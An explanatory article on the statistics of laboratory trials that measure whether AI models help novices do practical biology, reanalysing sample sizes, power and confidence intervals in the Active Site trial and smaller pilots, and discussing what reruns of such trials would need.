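# Sample size, cost and statistical power in replications of laboratory AI uplift trials

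## What a laboratory uplift trial measures and what a rerun is for

A laboratory uplift trial tests whether an AI model helps people do practical biology. The organisers recruit volunteers with little laboratory experience and give some of them the internet plus a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the others the internet alone. They then count how many in each group complete a set of hands-on tasks. Uplift is the increase in task success caused by access to the model. In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work rather than answer questions or write plans.

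Laboratory uplift trials are slow and small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-week trial with 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and they call it the largest and longest of its kind. With so few participants, chance strongly affects the result. A rerun repeats the design with new participants to check whether the original result was due to chance. If the rerun is as small as the original, chance affects it just as much, and it will often be inconclusive.

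### Why developers and governments want the answer

OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that the same AI abilities that speed up research could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. It added that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

Developers have written this worry into their release rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model. Anthropic has a similar threshold, CB-1, for weapons that already exist. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that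 accompanies the model, Anthropic treated that model as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that assesses chemical and biological risks from advanced models. The team passes its findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

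A wrong answer does harm in either direction. A developer that wrongly concludes its model gives no uplift may release it with too little protection. If it wrongly concludes that the model does give uplift, it spends months building filters that also block legitimate questions from scientists.

Under OpenAI's definition, the help must be "counterfactual", meaning it must go beyond what the novice could have managed without the model (OpenAI takes the tools available in 2021 as its baseline). Establishing this requires a comparison with people who don't have the model, and can't be done by examining the model alone.

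### Why question-and-answer tests fall short

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or computer tasks with a score, is much quicker to run than a trial. While models scored below biology experts, a company could cite the gap as a reason to think the risk was low. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, explains why that argument stopped working in an essay for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Newer models also outscore experts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221.

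A low benchmark score used to be decent evidence that a model was safe, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is dangerous. Hong and colleagues give two reasons. First, benchmarks are digital and mostly short, whereas laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally acquire by doing. Second, experts write the questions in many benchmarks, in technical language, whereas a novice at a bench has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Anthropic saw something similar when it had people probe Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, and the others carried them forward.

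How much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) argue that lab inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. A benchmark score does not help settle this dispute.

Testing people on written tasks only partly shows whether a model would help them in a laboratory. In OpenAI's early study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, experts with a model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet. The gain for students was 0.25 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI pointed out that information alone does not create a threat and that the study left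 out physical construction.

Many of the evaluations developers run today still don't measure how people perform in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, most of which appear from their titles to be question sets or prediction tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one laboratory workflow among the tests of GPT-6.2, but it is simulated, and the model works through it without a human participant.

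### The basic design

A wet-lab trial randomly assigns each volunteer to one of two groups, called arms. Volunteers in the internet-only arm may use search engines, videos and online textbooks, while those in the AI arm may also use the model. People differ widely in dexterity, patience and background. Random assignment spreads those differences across both arms, so only chance can make one arm more talented than the other. If the gap in results is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the model is the likely cause.

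Ordinary search engines now show AI answers, so a trial must actively keep AI out of the internet-only arm. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in that arm on both the devices and the network. They also blocked messaging and email for everyone and forbade homework. Before being randomly assigned to an arm, all participants took the same four-hour course in using LLMs.

A trial should define success in a way that leaves little to judgement, such as a measurement above a stated value. Assessors should not know which arm a sample came from, because knowing could bias borderline judgements. In the 2025 trial, participants handed in samples under code names, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected them, and staff mixed the two arms' samples before evaluating them. Participants do know whether they have a chatbot, so some of the measured effect could come from encouragement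 or disappointment.

The organisers also name a primary endpoint, the outcome that serves as the trial's main test, and register it before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report whichever came out best. The main analysis normally includes everyone randomly assigned to an arm and counts people who drop out as failures. Removing them might make the two arms less comparable, since people who give up with a model may differ from people who give up without one.

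The number that comes out is narrower than "the risk from this model". As Righetti points out, a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it as a single package, so it can understate what more practised users would achieve. The 2025 trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. (The word "uplift" has a looser use as well: Anthropic has experts rate a model's uplift from 0 to 4 after working with it. A wet-lab trial counts completed tasks.)

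### The statistics, in one invented trial

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. In the internet-only arm 20 succeed, and in the AI arm 30 do.

The base rate is the share of the internet-only arm that succeeds, here 20%. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, here 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 1.5. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. Both measures are useful because a rise from 2% to 3% also has a risk ratio of 1.5, but it means one extra success per hundred people instead of ten.

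Ten extra successes might be luck, since two random groups of 100 rarely have exactly the same number of successes even when the model is useless. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if access to AI makes no difference. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions (the z-test) gives a p-value of 0.051 for a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the AI arm's favour, and 0.10 for a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. Hong and colleagues chose a one-sided test because they wanted to know whether AI helps. With that test, a model that actively misled novices would show up only as "no significant uplift".

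A result is statistically significant when the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5%. That limit is also the false positive rate, so at 5%, about one in twenty trials of a model with no effect would still come out significant. The invented trial narrowly misses significance on the one-sided test, and one more success in the AI arm, 31 instead of 30, would have lowered the p-value to 0.037. Conclusions should therefore not depend much on which side of the limit a result falls. The p-value is also not the probability that the model has no effect, although people often read it that way.

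Power is about the opposite mistake, missing an effect that exists. It is the probability that a trial gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, a trial with 100 people per arm and a one-sided test at 5% has a power of about 50%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. In this example it is about 16 percentage points, or 18 with a two-sided test. The trial may still detect a smaller effect, but the probability is below 80%.

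The most useful number is probably the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level. For the risk difference it depends on the standard error, a measure of how much the result would bounce around from one trial to the next:

$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.061$

The standard error is 6.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed 10-point difference, from about −2 to 22 points. The data are compatible with a model that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it.

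Whether such an interval is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the developer determined before the trial that 15 points was the smallest uplift that would change a safety decision. The interval contains both zero and 15, so the result is inconclusive. The headline "no significant uplift" would be true but misleading.

### What a rerun is for

The first purpose of a rerun is to check whether the original result was due to chance. A single trial can produce a false positive or miss a real effect, and a rerun tests a new sample of participants.

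A rerun can also expose some mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the records of the 2025 trial. At one intermediate planning step, the original coding had 56 people in the AI arm making the right choice, but the participants' notebooks showed that at most 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked. A rerun might not have caught this error, because scoring new participants by the same rule would have reproduced it. Reruns are better at catching one-off problems, such as a faulty instrument or a bad batch of material.

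The 2025 trial took place in one laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with volunteers from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. Different equipment or participants might also change how much a model helps. Statisticians call real variation of this kind heterogeneity, and a rerun in the same building with similar recruits provides little evidence about it.

Using a newer model in a second trial makes it harder to tell whether the first result was right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If the second trial finds more uplift, the first result may still have been correct for its time. Righetti wants new trials about every six months to keep up with the models. Those trials are worth running, but they serve a different purpose from checking an old result.

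A rerun can agree with the original, contradict it, or be compatible with both a real effect and none. Here are three possible reruns of the invented trial, each with 100 people per arm and 20 successes in the internet-only arm:

| Successes in the AI arm | Risk difference | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 points | 3 to 27 | Agrees: contains the original 10 points and excludes zero |
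| 14 | −6 points | −16 to 4 | Points towards contradiction: excludes the original 10 points |
| 24 | 4 points | −7 to 15 | Compatible with both: contains zero and the original 10 points |

Given the result in the last row, a sceptic can say that the uplift has disappeared, a worried reader can say that the AI arm came out ahead again, and the data can't show which of them is right.

### Why some reruns are confidential

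Some reruns are never published in full, partly because their tasks may resemble steps towards something dangerous. A detailed account of where novices failed and what helped them succeed could help someone who intends harm. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks of publishing before it authorised publication.

Another reason is that participants may be using a model the public can't get. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so evaluators often remove the safeguards. The models in the 2025 trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for its uplift trials because refusals had lowered the scores. Transcripts from such sessions may contain answers that the released product withholds.

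Developers also guard their unreleased systems, for commercial as well as security reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate passages on the scope of its redactions and on its coverage of unreleased models. The results of a rerun on an unreleased system might reach the company and a few officials long before an outside statistician sees them, if one ever does.

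## The laboratory trials run so far

Four organisations have publicly reported how novices with an AI model fared in a real laboratory. Nearly everything the public knows about uplift in the laboratory comes from a 153-person trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a pilot with ten people, and Anthropic ran one with eight. AISI has described its studies in two sentences, without giving the number of participants.

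### Five tasks in eight weeks

Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, so a participant who attended every session spent 156 hours in the laboratory. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering, so they were not a random sample of the public. The team paid them by the hour and added a bonus for staying to the end.

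Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out what to use and how. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. They began with a warm-up task, pipetting (measuring tiny volumes accurately). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus. The fifth task was RNA quantification (measuring the amount of this genetic molecule in a sample).

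The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to use the product of one in the next.

Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and could switch between models or use several at once. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Because the available models changed and participants could combine them, the results can't be broken down by model. The block on AI in the internet-only arm mostly worked. Four of the 76 participants in that arm admitted to using AI tools occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

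### Four successes against five

In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only arm. The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The team calculated the p-value with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Taking the nine successes as given, the test calculates how often random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the AI arm. This would happen about 76% of the time, so the trial shows no sign of uplift on its main measure.

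The result does not rule out uplift either. An increase of 6.9 points on a base rate of 6.6% would slightly more than double the number of novices who succeed, and the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio is higher still. At the lower end, the data are compatible with a model that cuts the success rate by three quarters. Active Site acknowledges in its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18 (own calculation).

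Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of passing all three tasks is the product of the chances of passing each. This holds only if results on the tasks are independent, and here they clearly were not. In the internet-only arm, 14 of 76 people passed cloning and 9 passed virus production. If these results had been independent, about 1.7 people would be expected to pass both (14 × 9 / 76, own calculation), but at least five did. In the AI arm, the same calculation gives 2.2, and at least four people passed both. A few capable or persistent people seem to have passed several tasks each, so the primary endpoint depends heavily on how many of them were randomly assigned to each arm.

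### Cell culture and the other single tasks

The success rates for individual tasks look better for AI:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
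| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture is the closest to significance. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days) and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues conclude that access to AI improved performance in cell culture. This is reasonable given the speed and success figures together, but the success rates alone would not support so strong a conclusion.

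Some of their confidence comes from a second analysis, limited to the 128 participants, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished everything early. In this group, 51 participants with AI (79.7%) and 40 without it (62.5%) succeeded at cell culture, a difference of 17.2 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 31.8, p = 0.025). The result for the primary endpoint barely changes when the analysis is limited to this group.

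The p-value of 0.025 calls for caution for two reasons. First, selecting people by attendance gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because access to AI might affect who stays. There is little sign that this happened. The analysis removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the other, and two of those removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture (own calculation from the published rates). The second reason is more serious. The team tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, on the grounds that each task measures a different skill. If AI has no effect on any of them, four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The cell culture result is still the trial's strongest sign of uplift, and a rerun could naturally test it as the only prediction.

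Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so any advantage in cell culture carries over into the virus production figures. Assuming everyone who produced virus had first met the full cell culture standard, 14 of 53 eligible participants (26%) succeeded with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it (own calculation). Counting only eligible participants lowers the risk ratio from 1.54 to 1.23. Participants also chose which tasks to spend their time on, and the team released the tasks on different dates, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating a difference on a single task as the effect of AI on that task.

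Pooling the tasks and counting intermediate steps both gave results that leaned towards AI. But participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What changed before unblinding

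The team made several changes after registering the trial, all of them before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm.

On the second day, when few participants were passing the pipetting task, the team added a looser standard that let them move on to the core tasks. Anyone still below that standard by the tenth day could also move on. Before the first cloning sample came in, the team cut the minimum yield for that task to a fifth of the original, to match what the supplied kit could produce. After the last session, it cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original. It had given participants only small amounts of one material, and it based the new mark on what its own staff could achieve.

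The change to the pass mark for virus production matters most, because that task is part of the primary endpoint and the samples already existed when the mark was lowered. The people who chose the new mark did not know which arm each sample came from, so they could not have favoured either arm. But there might have been fewer than nine completions under the original, higher mark. A rerun should use the final pass marks from the start, because otherwise a difference between the two trials could come from the marking.

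The last change was to the statistical test. The team had registered a z-test, the approximation used for the invented trial in the previous section, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test because successes were so rare. This was clearly right for the primary endpoint. For cell culture, where 95 of 153 people succeeded, the z-test would have worked well enough, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042 instead of 0.059 (own calculation, without a continuity correction). Whether the trial's most promising secondary result counts as significant therefore depends on the test used. The team chose the test blind, which rules out deliberate selection, but the data are the same either way, so the choice shouldn't affect a reader's opinion of the model.

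### Pilots with ten people or fewer

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten could use the internet. Five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode. Participants had to get bacteria to take up a gene and make a harmless protein. The task took about three days, each stage depended on the one before, and everyone had two attempts.

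On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. The final result depends on the definition of success. In their text, Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four of five succeeded with ChatGPT and three of five without it. Their results table shows the same numbers completing the three days, but a laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three people with ChatGPT and two without. The methods section defines success as detecting the protein, so three against two is probably the better count. (The text also describes one person in the internet-only arm succeeding on the first attempt and "one additional participant" on the second, but gives the total as three, not two.) By either definition, the arms differ by one person.

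Three successes in the ChatGPT arm against one in the other is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, even though the difference is threefold. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, there are 210 ways to choose those four. In 55 of them, at least three of the four are in the ChatGPT arm, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 26% of the time. The same calculation gives 50% for both versions of the final result.

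With five people per arm, very few outcomes can reach significance at all. These are own calculations with a one-sided Fisher's exact test at 5%:

| Successes with AI | Successes without AI | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.024 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.024 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.083 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 0.083 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0.103 | No |

A trial of this size can reach statistical significance only if nearly everyone in one group succeeds and nearly everyone in the other fails. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, as on the first attempt, it would miss the effect about six times in seven (a power of about 14%).

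Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so some people in the internet-only arm had more than the internet, which makes the final counts harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot lacked statistical power and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies at all. They write that people vary too much and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should concentrate on how and where AI changes what people do. Their observations support watching participants closely. For example, an earlier version of the setup, with a model that handled video and voice, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which counting successes would not have revealed. The claim about regulators is less convincing, because developers' release rules depend on whether a model gives novices meaningful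 help, and describing novices' mistakes doesn't establish how much the model helps them.

Anthropic ran a still smaller pilot in 2024, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on all the tasks, including the people without Claude. Anthropic reasonably concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence about uplift either way, though it did suggest that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed. Anthropic published no success counts. If there were four people per arm and all eight succeeded, the 95% interval for the risk difference, calculated by Hong and colleagues' method, would still run from about −49 to 49 percentage points.

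When nearly everyone succeeds without AI, there is little left for AI to improve. The Los Alamos team had this problem and recommends tasks that very few people, ideally none, can complete without a model. In the Active Site trial, only 5 of 76 people met the primary endpoint with the internet alone. That left plenty of room for improvement, but so few people succeeded in either arm that the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Cell culture was the only task in that trial with a base rate near the middle, which the organisers had not predicted because they expected novices to find it difficult.

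### What AISI has disclosed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) makes the most positive claim about laboratory work but gives the least detail. It says that novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to an LLM, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the success rate of people without AI. Without that success rate, the uplift could be anything from large to zero. In the Active Site trial, for example, 53 people succeeded at cell culture with AI, but 42 succeeded without it.

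The link between use and success may also reflect motivation. Motivated people may both ask the model more questions and work more carefully at the bench, in which case they would have done better anyway. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and did not find it. Each standard step up in AI use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so their data are too imprecise to support or contradict AISI's observation.

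AISI also reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9), but this figure concerns written plans, not laboratory results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, shows a similar gap between computer-based tasks and laboratory work. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks, while for novices doing laboratory work it relies on the 153-person trial.

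### Sizes, interval widths and the missing rerun

The intervals for Los Alamos in this table are own calculations with Newcombe's method, which the Active Site team also used.

| Trial | People (AI / internet) | Outcome | Successes (AI / internet) | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 / 76 | All three core tasks | 4 / 5 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 17 |
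| Hong and colleagues | 77 / 76 | Cell culture | 53 / 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 30 |
| Hong and colleagues, regular attenders | 64 / 64 | Cell culture | 51 / 40 | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 30 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 / 5 | First attempt completed | 3 / 1 | 40 (−16 to 73) | 89 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 / 5 | Protein confirmed | 3 / 2 | 20 (−32 to 60) | 92 |
| Anthropic | 8 in total | Basic protocols | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
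| AISI | Not published | "Hard wet lab tasks" | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The primary endpoint of the Active Site trial has the narrowest interval in percentage points. Rare outcomes vary less in absolute terms, because a success rate near 6% can't fall very far. As a ratio, this result is the less precise of the trial's two main results. The upper end of its interval is about eleven times the lower end (0.24 to 2.62), compared with less than twice for cell culture (0.97 to 1.62). Which scale matters depends on whether the safety decision concerns the number of extra people who succeed or the factor by which AI multiplies the success rate.

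None of these trials repeats another. The Los Alamos pilot used a different model and task, recruited employees of a national laboratory and allowed expert help, so even a clear result there could not have confirmed or refuted Active Site's. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of any wet-lab uplift trial, and the system cards that developers released during the year don't seem to contain one. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues described studies with newer models as still to come. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial but has not published a second set of results.

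## How many participants a trial needs

Active Site enrolled 153 people because a calculation before the trial showed that it needed about 150. The arithmetic was correct, but it assumed success rates that were much too high, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Anyone planning a rerun has to do the same calculation, but can now use a measured base rate.

### The formula

Organisers start from four numbers: the base rate they expect, the success rate they expect with AI, the significance limit and the power they want. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives $n$, the number of people in each arm:

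$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha \sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$

Here $p_1$ is the expected base rate, $p_2$ is the expected success rate with AI, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two.

The term $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference must exceed zero to count as significant. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5% and 1.96 for a two-sided one. The term $z_\beta$ is the number of standard errors by which the true difference must exceed that threshold to give the desired power. If the true difference were exactly at the threshold, the observed difference would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives 80% power, and setting it to 1.282 gives 90%.

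The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. The one beside $z_\alpha$ applies if AI makes no difference, and the one beside $z_\beta$ applies if AI has the expected effect. The denominator is the square of the difference between the arms, so a trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect a difference half as large.

Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test at 5% with 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three core tasks, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The average of the two rates is 29.6%, which gives:

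$n = \frac{(1.645 \times 0.646 + 1.282 \times 0.627)^2}{0.216^2} \approx 75$

That makes 150 people in total. The team aimed for 160 to allow for dropouts and got 153. With the same expected success rates, 80% power would have required 55 people per arm, and a two-sided test at 90% power would have required 92 (own calculations). The choice of power and test affects the sample size much less than the expected success rates do.

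### Why Active Site's plan failed

The team built its two success rates from guesses about the single tasks, using pilot simulations:

| Task | Internet only: planned | Internet only: observed | With AI: planned | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
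| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the three planned rates for the internet-only arm, as if the tasks were independent, gives 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13.0%. The team assumed a moderate correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, because people who are good at one are probably good at the other, and this raised the figure to 18.8%. (The same method gives 39.4% for the AI arm instead of the published 40.4%. The gap may come from the simulation, and the lower figure would have raised the requirement only from 75 to about 82 per arm.)

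Modest errors in the guessed rates compound when the rates are multiplied. If each of the three true rates is a fifth lower than the guess, their product is only about half what the planners expected (0.8³ = 0.51). If that happens in both arms, the required sample rises from 75 to 179 per arm (own calculation).

Active Site's guesses for cloning and virus production were much further off than that, each more than three times the observed rate. Its guess for cell culture was almost exactly right, which is odd, since Hong and colleagues write that novices did much better at it than anticipated. Multiplying the observed single-task rates gives a base rate of only 1.2%, so the trial's base rate would have been even lower than 6.6% if success on the tasks had not been correlated.

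Hong and colleagues say the trial was underpowered because of its low completion rates, which is true if AI multiplies novices' existing success rate but not if it adds a fixed number of percentage points. With 6.6% succeeding in one arm and 28.2% in the other, which is the planned gap of 21.6 points, a trial of this size would have had over 95% power. The team had expected AI to multiply success by about 2.15, which would raise a base rate of 6.6% to 14.2%. The trial had about 46% power to detect that smaller difference, and reaching 90% would have taken 276 people per arm (own calculations, using the normal approximation behind the formula).

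The multiplying version seems more plausible for a chain of hard tasks, because a person can get through one task with AI's help and still fail at the next, but nobody has enough data to be sure.

The team also misjudged which tasks AI would help with most. It expected AI to add 27 points in cloning, 21 in virus production and 5 in cell culture, but cell culture showed the biggest gain and cloning showed none. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure in cloning to bad advice from the models of the time on its computational steps, so a rerun with 2026 models might have a larger effect to detect.

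### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was running, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone knew it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

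The survey behind these forecasts came too late to inform Hong and colleagues' figure of 75 people per arm, although they mention the forecasts just before giving it. The forecasts also don't support that figure, because at 12% and 27% the formula gives 118 people per arm for 90% power, and the trial at its actual size would have had about 76% power (own calculations). If the organisers had run the survey a few months earlier, they would have had reason to recruit about 80 more people or accept lower power.

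The groups differed a good deal. Superforecasters gave medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists gave 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest to the real result, though the groups were small and their ranking is not certain. Entering each group's medians into the formula gives 281 people per arm for the superforecasters and 388 for the virologists, again at 90% power. The virologists expected far more novices to succeed, but they expected AI to add only 10 points, and a 10-point difference is hard to see when a third of people succeed anyway. (A difference between two medians is not necessarily the difference a typical forecaster had in mind, so these figures are rough.)

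After learning the results, the forecasters also predicted what repeats of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the base rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial with 80% power would need about 510 people per arm to detect a difference at 11%, and nearly 50,000 per arm at 7%. These forecasts may well be too low, given how quickly the models have improved. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Still, an organiser who believed the median forecast would have little reason to expect a significant result from a repeat in 2026.

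Large effects can be detected with fewer participants. In their survey, Parry and colleagues asked what people would conclude if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given this result, the median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial needs only about 39 people per arm to have 80% power to detect that fivefold effect, so even a rerun half the size of the original would probably detect it.

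### What different sample sizes can detect

A planner with a measured base rate no longer has to guess $p_1$. The table assumes that 6.6% of the internet-only arm succeeds. We calculated all its figures with the formula above.

| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | Per arm, 80% power | Per arm, 90% power | Per arm, 80% power, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold increase | 9.2% | 1,293 | 1,791 | 2,785 |
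| Doubling | 13.2% | 253 | 349 | 544 |
| Tripling | 19.8% | 81 | 111 | 174 |
| Rise of 15 points | 21.6% | 66 | 91 | 142 |

The columns for 80% and 90% power use a one-sided test at 5%, and the last column uses a two-sided test at 0.5%.

The table includes a 1.4-fold row because Hong and colleagues estimated an effect of about that size for a typical single task, after pooling all five tasks. Nobody knows whether the effect on the whole chain is similar. If it is, a trial would need nearly 2,600 participants, who would spend about 400,000 hours in the laboratory on Active Site's schedule. A rerun of the original size could detect a rise of 15 points, which is the example of a larger uplift that Righetti gives in the essay for METR.

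Active Site's minimum detectable effect falls between the last two rows. With about 76 novices per arm and a base success rate of 6.6%, the trial had 80% power to detect a rise of roughly 14 points, to about 20%, or triple the base rate. A planner who wants to detect a smaller effect has to pay for more participants or choose an endpoint on which more of them succeed.

The stricter limit comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which gives 33 recommendations for trials of this kind. It proposes using a p-value limit of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, and basing the sample size on a limit at least that strict. The reason given is that early studies set precedents for a young field, so false positives are especially harmful. The last column treats the limit as two-sided. Active Site's plan would have needed 147 people per arm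 under this rule instead of 75.

A stricter limit is doubtful for safety trials because, at a fixed sample size, it means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. With Active Site's sample size, it would have cut the power to detect a tripling in the number of capable novices from about 78% to 34% (own calculation). Missing a real increase of that size could be worse than temporarily adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. The same guidelines allow a looser limit for direct replications, so a faithful rerun could keep the original 5%.

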